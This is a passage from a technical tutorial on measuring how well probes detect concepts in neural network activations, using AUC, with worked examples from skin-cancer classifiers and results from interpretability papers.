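Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both can be approximated from the AUC alone, as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.85 they are 0.739 and 0.781, which gives:

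| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 |

For a rare concept, the number of positives limits the precision of the AUC estimate, even if the test set is very large. With only 20 positives, raising the number of negatives from 20 to 2,000 barely improves that precision.

A 95% interval of roughly two standard errors either side works well for large samples. For the nine photographs it would run from 0.57 to 1.13, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. The bootstrap avoids this problem:

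1. Draw m positives at random from the test positives, allowing repeats, and n negatives in the same way.
2. Calculate the AUC of this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If patients contributed several photographs each, the tester should resample patients instead of photographs, or the interval will be too narrow. To compare two probes, the tester scores both on each resampled set and looks at the spread of the difference in AUC. The bootstrap fails when the probe separates a small test set perfectly, because every resample then has an AUC of 1 and the interval has no width.

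This procedure keeps the trained probe fixed, so it measures how much the AUC depends on the choice of test photographs, but not training photographs. Published tables often report a different kind of variation. For example, the ± figures for concept AUC in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) are standard deviations over three training runs. If all the runs use the same test images, a small spread shows that training is repeatable, but the AUC could still change considerably with new test images.

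Choosing the best layer on the test set adds a bias that neither kind of interval accounts for. Suppose a network has 24 layers, none of which carries information about the ruler, and the test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives. Each layer's AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 24 AUCs will average about 0.58. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, it will average about 0.68. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

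Choosing the layer on the validation set avoids this bias. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) chose its probe in the same way, using the area under the precision–recall curve on validation data.

### Concepts with more than two values

Some concepts have more than two values, such as whether a ruler is white, black or transparent. The usual approach is to calculate an AUC for each value against all the others and average them. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*.

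Computing AUC for one value against the rest can mislead when the values have an order and the probe gives only one score. Suppose a score for streaks in a lesion ranks every "irregular" example above every "regular" one, and every "regular" one above every "absent" one. If the three groups are the same size, the AUC for "regular" against the rest is 0.5, because half of the other examples score higher and half score lower. The tester can instead train a separate probe for each value, or take all pairs of examples with different values and compute the share that the score puts in the right order.

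Counting pairs also works for a continuous concept, such as the visible length of a ruler, and gives the ordinary AUC when the concept has only two values. The alternative is to pick a cut-off, say 5 cm, and label anything longer as positive. This treats lengths of 4.9 and 5.1 cm as opposites and lengths of 5.1 and 30 cm as the same, so the AUC depends on the cut-off.

The cut-off for counting a concept as present affects what the AUC measures. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect seven features that dermatologists look for. They labelled the pigment lines in a lesion as 0 if absent, 0.5 if typical and 1 if atypical, but counted every label above 0 as present when calculating the AUC. The mean AUC over the seven features was 0.849, but a detector could have a high AUC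 for pigment lines without being able to tell typical lines from atypical ones.

Atypical lines, unlike typical ones, are a warning sign of melanoma. When Rahman and colleagues tested the same detector on 200 images from another centre, the AUC for atypical against typical lines was only 0.58, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.66. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives nearly the same interval if the 200 images are split evenly between the two groups. The AUCs for streaks, regression structures and blue-whitish veil on these images ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

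### Averaging over concepts

The mean AUC can be high even when the probes miss one concept completely. If nine concepts have an AUC of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.5, the mean is 0.905. A reader who sees only the mean can't distinguish this from ten concepts that all score about 0.9. If the tenth concept is the ruler, the mean is almost useless for answering the auditor's question.

Weighting the concepts by frequency makes this worse. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a mean that weights each concept by its number of positive examples. If the nine easy concepts have 500 positives each and the tenth has 20, the weighted mean is 0.948.

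Pooling every score from every concept into a single AUC can be even more misleading. For example, one concept might be present in 90% of photographs and another in 10%. A "detector" that outputs 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, whatever the photograph, has an AUC of 0.5 for each concept. But its pooled AUC is 0.90, because most positives belong to the common concept and most negatives to the rare one.

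Pooled accuracy has the same weakness. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that detects pain in sheep from their facial features. Two common states, flat ears and open eyes, made up 72% of the 1,941 annotated regions, so the pooled concept accuracy mainly reflected these states and hid how the model handled the rare ones that matter for detecting pain. The study recommends reporting each concept's recall and frequency. For concept AUC, the equivalent is a table with each concept's AUC, interval and number of positives.

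### Single neurons and unlabelled directions

The same calculation works without a probe if the activation of one neuron is used as the score. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses it to find out what a neuron responds to. The paper's method, INVERT, searches for the concept that gives the highest AUC for that neuron. The candidates include the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled pictures), 473 broader categories, and combinations formed with "and", "or" and "not".

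For one neuron in the image-recognition network ResNet18, the best-matching concept was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. These vehicles appear in only 0.3% of the pictures. When Bykov and colleagues required the concept to cover at least 1% of the pictures, the best match was a broader description of public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82.

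A neuron's label also depends on which concepts are on the list. INVERT first labelled another ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

The published formula for INVERT counts only pairs in which the positive example scores strictly higher than the negative one, so ties add nothing to the score. Ties are common because many neurons output exactly zero for much of their input. A neuron that fires on half of the positives and none of the negatives would score 0.5 by that formula, but 0.75 if each tie counted as half.

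The search can also find a match by luck, as choosing the best layer can. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. For a neuron that responds to nothing in particular, the AUC for each class has a standard error of about 0.04, and the highest of the 1,000 AUCs would average about 0.63. INVERT reports a p-value for each match, but about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.99 in the examples are too high to be luck alone, but a match near 0.6 would need checking on new pictures.

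Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, also found that INVERT's measure often fails to penalize missing labels, for linear probes as well as neurons. They took concepts that matched a neuron or probe and randomly removed half of the positive labels, which should lower the score. INVERT's measure fell by more than 0.001 in only 53% of cases, compared with 99% for the corresponding area under the precision–recall curve.

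This happens mostly because the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on every picture of a dog and nothing else, and dogs appear in 1% of pictures. If half of the dogs lose their label, they count as negatives and tie with the dogs that are still labelled, but they make up only about 0.5% of all negatives. The AUC drops from 1 to 0.9975, while precision drops from 1 to 0.5. A neuron or probe can therefore have a very high AUC for a rare concept even if it detects something twice as broad.

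Precision–recall area did worse than INVERT's measure in another test by Oikarinen and colleagues, which checked how well each measure picked out the correct description of neurons with a known function. Precision–recall area scored 0.69 out of 1, and INVERT's measure scored 0.76. The ordinary correlation between activations and labels did best, at 0.88, and also passed the test with missing labels.

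Researchers also use AUC to score directions that an algorithm finds in the activations without any concept labels. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) compared several such algorithms on pictures of coloured shapes. One of them found directions with an average AUC of 0.907 for colours and shapes. But combining its scores for "red" and "sphere", for example, did not identify red spheres as well as it should have. AUC measures each concept separately, so it can't show whether the directions can be combined accurately.

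### Mean concept AUC in studies of bottleneck models

Studies of concept bottleneck models often report the mean AUC over all concepts, along with a measure of how well the model predicts the final label. Debole and colleagues chose AUC over accuracy because many concepts are rare and because some models produce similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For standard bottleneck models trained on human labels, they report a mean AUC of 0.99 on synthetic pictures of shapes, 0.91 on birds and 0.75 on celebrity faces.

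Here the scores come from the model's own concept layer, so there is no separate probe to train. The mean AUC measures how well the layer predicts its intended concepts, but not what other information its scores contain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore calculate a full grid of AUCs, using each learned concept to predict every true concept. The diagonal contains the usual concept AUCs. They compare the other entries with a second grid, which measures how well the true concepts predict each other, because some overlap is normal when concepts occur together.

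The same studies also use "AUC" for other quantities. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an "Int-AUC", which is the area under a curve of label accuracy as correct values replace the model's concept predictions. It also reports a true concept AUC for the concepts not yet corrected. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion and insertion curves to track task performance as concepts are removed or restored. The area under these curves is also called "AUC", but it does not measure how well positives are ranked above negatives.

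## Checking that a high concept AUC reflects the concept

Suppose a ruler probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 on photographs it has never seen. Its scores track the ruler labels, but several things could produce this AUC. The probe may have learned to recognise the clinics that use rulers. A probe trained on a network with random weights might have scored as high, or one trained on the pixels alone. The probe may also respond to something that tends to accompany rulers, such as melanoma. Testers use a series of baselines to check the first three explanations. A probe that responds to melanoma can pass all of these baselines, so testers need a different kind of check for the fourth.

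### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and score it on the test set. The AUC should be close to 0.5. A much higher AUC suggests a fault in the procedure, such as using the test set to pick the best of many layers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this control for probes on language models, and the probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance.

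Shuffling every label separately can't reveal a probe that recognises clinics, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the clinic. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) solved this problem for language. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. Its control task gave each word one random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

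| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the largest one can memorise most of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably make the larger probes more selective. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer make more use of word identity.

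The same subtraction works for AUC. In the skin-cancer example, the tester would give each clinic a random label and train a probe to predict it. If that probe succeeds on new photographs from the same clinics, the activations encode which clinic each photograph came from, and the ruler probe could also be using that information.

When a control shuffles labels within groups, the right grouping depends on the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284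 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Selectivity is still a standard measure. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to follow 12 concepts through the training of two language models.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Even when a probe passes a control task, its accuracy on the concept can come from information that was already in the input, because even layers with random weights preserve much of that information. Two similar photographs, for example, usually produce similar activations before any training. The next baseline is therefore the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights.

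Sometimes training makes almost no difference to probe scores. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network trained to design molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and no property's score differed by more than 0.036. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes did not detect the change.

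In other cases training accounts for part of the score. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.76 to 0.84 from a search for readable features in three trained language models, and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained versions. One of the models, Mistral 7B, scored 0.844 trained and 0.679 untrained, so about half of its margin over 0.5 was there before training.

A single random network could score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones and uses 100 in its experiments. In a test of whether a small language model represents geographical space, the last layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

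If a probe gets the same AUC on an untrained network as on the trained one, its AUC is not evidence that training taught the network the concept. The concept can still be recovered from the trained network, which may rely on it. For example, a lesion's colour is probably easy to read from layers with random weights, but a trained classifier could depend on it heavily.

The third baseline trains a classifier on the raw input instead of the network's activations. For text, this classifier usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to the rarer ones. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared this baseline with probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF gave AUCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes. For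 Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes.

Word counts predict some concepts better than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they reach AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which often involve distinctive words. They did less well on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" reverse a word's meaning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore scores a probe only by its margin over the best baseline that has no access to the activations.

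That margin depends on the classifier used for the raw input. Since the activations can't contain anything about the photograph that the pixels lack, a powerful enough image classifier could match the probe. The comparison is informative when both classifiers are simple, because it then measures how much easier the concept is to read from the network's activations than from the pixels.

### Counting the effort

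AUC and accuracy measure how well the finished probe works, but not how hard the concept was to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the two. They calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label costs one bit. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, it costs −log₂ p, or about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. The receiver needs the probe as well, and one of their two methods accounts for this without sending it:

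1. Send the first block of labels at the full price.
2. Have the sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to send the next block more cheaply.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. A probe that has to memorise clinics might learn nothing until it has seen 500 photographs, and then do equally well. Its total would be 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needed far more data.

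Description length can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's input layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173,000 bits to send, compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, while the real tags always had the shorter description length.

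Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Replacing the weights above ELMo's input layer with random ones lowered the accuracy for parts of speech only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the number of bits needed to send the labels by 53%.

### Simple or expressive probes?

Control tasks and description length both count heavy memorisation against a probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagree with this approach. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a concept T and the activations R:

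I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The information the activations carry about the concept is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the concept and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known, both in bits. A probe's expected loss per label can't be lower than H(T | R), so a less accurate probe can only underestimate the information. The tester should therefore use the best probe available, however complex. In this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues add that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words.

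Hewitt and Liang favor simple probes mainly because a powerful one can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and prove a version of it. Under a mild assumption, the language model BERT gives different sentences different activations, so its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language and nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easily information can be extracted. Description length is one candidate.

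Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model to do the task instead of training a separate classifier. Its selectivity of 19.8 points was the lowest among the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes this contradiction to the fact that activations contain word identity, which completely determines the random tags. Selectivity relies on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict those tags.

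Whether a linear or an expressive probe is better depends on the claim. A linear probe is better for showing that a network has put the ruler into an easily usable form, because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. An expressive probe is better for showing that a network has discarded information, such as the patient's sex. Hewitt and Liang also found expressive probes useful for predicting which words in a sentence depend on which. A probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for their simplest probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that does the job, running control tasks, and justifying any added complexity separately.

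### A probe that reads only the diagnosis

A ruler probe can pass every baseline so far without responding to rulers at all. Suppose 90% of the photographs with a ruler show melanomas, compared with 10% of those without. The "ruler" probe outputs 1 for a melanoma and 0 for anything else. For a random photograph with a ruler and a random one without, there are four possibilities:

| With a ruler | Without a ruler | Probability | Order |
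|---|---|---|---|
| melanoma | benign | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | correct |
| melanoma | melanoma | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | tie |
| benign | benign | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | tie |
| benign | melanoma | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | wrong |

Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90. If the tester compares only photographs with the same diagnosis, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

There is a real risk that a probe trained to detect rulers reads the diagnosis instead, because training pushes a skin-cancer network to make the diagnosis easy to read. Such a probe would still outperform probes trained on shuffled or random labels. It would also outperform a probe on an untrained network, which can't diagnose melanoma, and probably a simple classifier on the pixels. Its description length would be short too. These baselines can show that the probe reads something the network learned, but not that it reads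 the ruler.

A within-class AUC, calculated separately for melanomas and benign lesions, exposes the problem, but it is imprecise when there are few examples of the rare combinations. With 100 photographs of each class, only 10 benign lesions would have a ruler, so the standard error of the benign AUC would be about 0.10 for a probe at chance.

Holding the diagnosis constant doesn't hold constant everything related to it. If dermatologists use rulers mostly for the most suspicious melanomas, a probe that reads the network's cancer score could still have an AUC above 0.5 among melanomas. The tester can also limit the comparison to photographs with similar cancer scores. Matching on several related properties soon makes the groups too small, so a variance decomposition, which divides the variation in the probe's scores among the properties, is more practical.

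### Equal AUCs, different scores

A within-class AUC detects a probe that uses only the diagnosis, but not one that uses both the diagnosis and the ruler. Klein (2026) shows why in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be defined the same way for a nuisance attribute, a different property that may be correlated with the concept. The two scores to compare are T and T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1.

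T and T + aN both have an AUC of 1. With T + aN, positives score 1 or 1 + a and negatives score 0 or a. Since a is less than 1, every positive scores higher than every negative. But changing only the nuisance changes T + aN by a and does not change T. If a is 0.8, a melanoma without a ruler scores 0.8 on T + aN, close to the score of 1 for a benign lesion with a ruler. The within-class AUC is also 1, because adding 0.8 to every melanoma's score does not change their order.

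Klein uses four measures to look for this problem:

- **DEC** is the ordinary concept AUC, on test data with the same correlation between T and N as the training data.
- **Leak** measures how well the score predicts the nuisance among examples with the same value of T. It is the distance of that AUC from 0.5, averaged over the two values of T.
- **CONFLICT** is the concept AUC on examples where T and N disagree, such as rulers beside benign lesions and melanomas without rulers.
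- **CF** is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between positives and negatives on data without the correlation. It is positive if the score moves as the correlation in the training data would predict.

For T + 0.8N, DEC is 1, Leak is 0.5 (its maximum) and CF is 0.8. CONFLICT is also 1, so it doesn't reveal the score's dependence on N in this noiseless example. Real scores vary more, and extra weight on the nuisance then puts some of the conflicting examples in the wrong order. A score of −N would also get a CONFLICT of 1, even though it doesn't include T. Klein therefore treats CONFLICT as a stress test.

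Klein applied these measures to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. Each setting had 70 standard probes, covering seven layers and three ways of fitting a direction, each trained on three samples of 2,000 texts. People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. Two language models then judged whether each edit left the concept unchanged. The table shows CF for probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01, when T and N agreed in 90% of the training texts.

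| Texts | Concept / nuisance | Edits accepted | CF, Qwen | CF, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | service / food sentiment | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse / gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment / negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment / first person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

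In the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments about food moved the scores of Qwen's "service" probes by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The best of these probes had an AUC of 0.966, but the AUC of every Qwen probe within 0.01 of that fell to between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews where food and service differed in quality. In the biographies, 65 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best one, with an AUC of about 0.998, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

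AUC didn't reliably rise or fall with CF. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Synonym swaps, which changed neither property, hardly changed the scores, so the large shifts were not just due to the text being edited.

In ordinary Amazon reviews, words such as "not" appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance had the same correlation with sentiment, the probes absorbed first-person wording at least as much as negation. This suggests that probes absorb a nuisance because it correlates with the concept in their training data, even if the two are unrelated elsewhere.

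Most of the effect disappeared after training on data without the correlation. For the most accurate probes, CF stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings. On the restaurant reviews, CF for Qwen's probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Food and service sentiment had similar directions in the activations, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one can pick up some of the other even when trained on balanced data. Qwen's best AUC on these reviews also fell from 0.966 to 0.924, partly because the nuisance no longer helped predict the concept.

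If balanced training data are not available, choosing the probe differently can help. The usual choice is the probe with the highest AUC on a development set. Klein also tried choosing by CONFLICT, which needs nuisance labels but no edited texts. Another option was to include probes fitted after erasing the nuisance's average effect from the activations. The table shows the CF of the chosen probe for Qwen.

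| Setting | Highest AUC | Highest CONFLICT | Highest CONFLICT, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These choices lowered the average AUC by at most 0.012. Choosing by Leak was less reliable and made the probes more sensitive to negation.

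Klein lists several limits. Each setting tests one named nuisance, so a probe that passes may still respond to others. Agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate, and the edits they accepted may not be typical. This matters most for the restaurant reviews, where CF for the most accurate Qwen probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits but from 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. Klein also created the correlations by resampling and tested only linear probes on two fairly small models. The edits measure what a probe's score responds to in the text, not what the model uses to produce its output.

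### Image probes that read the background

Images have the same problem, and the nuisance is often the background. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 objects, such as cars and horses, on the activations of a ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative examples per probe. For each object, they then collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a second probe with those pictures as the positives.

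The second probe was trained without any examples labelled as containing the object, but it still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object.

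The way the pictures were chosen weakens this conclusion. Pictures that the first probe scores highly tend to have activations further along its direction, whatever that direction represents. A second probe trained on them would recover part of that direction even if the first probe detected only the object and its mistakes were due to noise. The experiment does show that a probe can be accurate without being trained on examples of the concept, but it can't show how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from the surroundings.

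The researchers got more direct evidence by cutting out each object, placing it on a random background without that object, and testing the original probes again. Average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, this corresponds to a drop in AUC from about 0.91 to 0.57. Some of the drop may come from the composite pictures looking unnatural, but other checks also suggested that the probes relied on the surroundings. For example, probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they were detecting sky.

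Probes trained to match the object's outline lost less accuracy when the backgrounds changed. The best version, which ignored the object's position, scored 72.8% on ordinary pictures and 60.7% on the changed backgrounds. More training examples also helped standard classifiers, but hardly improved the accuracy of the difference of means, because one horse on a beach barely changes the average when the other 99 stand on grass.

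The standard probe would score higher on ordinary accuracy than the outline-trained probe, although the outline-trained probe is better at finding the object itself. The equivalent test for the ruler probe is to edit rulers into and out of photographs and check that the score rises and falls accordingly, then change the lesion and check that the score stays the same.

### What a low AUC means

A low AUC is also open to several explanations, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from one that a network does not encode the concept. Too few examples can hide a concept that is clearly present. Suppose a ruler shifts the activations by two standard deviations along one direction in a layer of 512 activations, all with equal and independent noise. The best possible AUC is 0.92. A difference-of-means probe would get approximately:

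| Examples of each kind | AUC |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 70 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |

With few examples, small errors in the averages of the other 511 activations add up and outweigh the ruler's signal. The tester can check for this by training the probe on a quarter, half and all of the examples. If the AUC is still rising, the probe needs more data. Word-count classifiers have the same problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUC of 0.836 for toxicity with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

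Wrong labels put a ceiling on the AUC. If a test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives and a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, a probe with a true AUC of A will appear to have

AUC = ½ + (1 − 2e)(A − ½).

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe gets a measured AUC of 0.90, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.90 gets 0.82. Errors in the training labels can reduce the score further. A second person can label some of the photographs to roughly estimate how common such errors are.

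The concept may also be readable at a different layer or token, or have a non-linear form. Version C of the small skin classifier relies on the ruler, but its activation is +1 for a white ruler, −1 for a black one and 0 for no ruler. If both colours are equally common, half of the photographs with a ruler score above every photograph without one and the other half score below them all, so a linear probe gets an AUC of exactly 0.5. A probe on the square of the activation would get 1.

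To narrow down the explanations for a low AUC, the tester can train a probe on a different pretrained network with the same photographs and labels. If the new probe detects rulers with an AUC of 0.95 while the original stays near 0.5, bad labels are an unlikely cause. The tester can then try more examples, other layers and more expressive probes on the original network. If these all fail too, the network has probably discarded the information about rulers or stored it in a form that is very hard to extract.

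## Comparing concept AUC with task accuracy

Studies often report concept AUC next to task accuracy, but neither is a check on the other, because in an ordinary network either can be high when the other is low. A skin classifier could be 95% accurate, and a probe could detect irregular borders with an AUC of 0.95, without the network using borders to diagnose melanoma.

Concept AUC depends only on h, the part of the network that turns a photograph into activations. Task accuracy also depends on g, the part that turns the activations into an output. Replacing g with a function that always outputs "benign" would reduce accuracy to the share of benign lesions but leave the AUC of every probe on those activations unchanged. Conversely, a network could discard all information about rulers and still diagnose every lesion correctly. A concept can also be easy to recover without being needed. Ravichander,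 Belinkov and Hovy's probes recovered tense about as well from networks whose training data made tense useless as from networks trained on ordinary data.

Concept AUC and task accuracy can still rise together if the concept is correlated with the label. Suppose again that 90% of photographs with a ruler show melanomas, compared with 10% of those without. If the network's diagnosis is right with probability q on every kind of photograph, a probe that uses only the diagnosis detects rulers with an AUC of 0.1 + 0.8q. Raising the accuracy of the diagnosis from 80% to 95% would then raise the ruler AUC from 0.74 to 0.86, even if the network made no use of rulers.

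### When the concepts limit accuracy

Accuracy does have a limit if the label predictor receives the true concepts and nothing else. It can't distinguish two photographs with the same concepts, so it has to give them the same label. Its best choice for each combination of concepts c is the label y that most often goes with it. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

maximum accuracy = Σ_c max_y P(c, y),

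where P(c, y) is the share of examples with combination c and label y. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations. With ten equally common classes, P(c, y) can't exceed 10%, so accuracy can't exceed 4 × 10% = 40%. Perfect concept detectors, each with an AUC of 1, would not change this.

The limit can be low even with many concepts. Alshami and colleagues tested bottleneck models on PartImageNet, which has pictures of 158 classes of animals and objects, with 40 labelled parts. Forty yes-or-no concepts have over a trillion possible combinations, but these parts, such as "quadruped head" and "bird wing", belong to only 11 broad types of thing. If the concepts revealed only the type and all classes were equally common, the limit would be 11/158, or 7%. Knowing which parts are visible helps a little, and a label predictor trained on the true concepts reached about 12%.

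How well a real bottleneck model can perform depends on the scores it passes to its label predictor. Hard scores are yes-or-no values. Soft scores can take many values, such as a probability of 0.83, and some models pass a whole vector for each concept. Alshami and colleagues compared three models with hard scores, three with soft scores or vectors, and an ordinary network of the same basic design.

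| Dataset | Classes / concepts | Hard: concept accuracy, task accuracy | Soft: concept accuracy, task accuracy | Ordinary network: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 158 / 40 | 98%, 9–10% | 98–99%, 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 20 / 89 | 96–97%, 52–70% | 77–96%, 80–83% | 89% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 / 112 | 96%, 72–73% | 72–96%, 70–74% | 73% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models had almost perfect concept accuracy but rarely identified the class. The concept figures are accuracies, not AUCs, and always answering "absent" would give about 92%, because the average training picture shows only about three of the 40 parts. But better concept detectors could not have helped much, since even the true concepts gave only 12% class accuracy.

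The soft models reached about six times that accuracy with the same 40 concepts, so their scores must carry information that the true concepts lack. The gap on Pascal-Part is harder to interpret because Alshami and colleagues report no accuracy for the true concepts there, and they note that hard models are also more difficult to train. On CUB, the soft model with the lowest concept accuracy, 72%, had the highest task accuracy, 74%.

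Task accuracy can also be low when concept scores are high, because small errors add up. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct, so a single false alarm makes the model reject a valid board. If each concept detector is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the model rejects 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). At 97% it rejects 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution of the pictures, each detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

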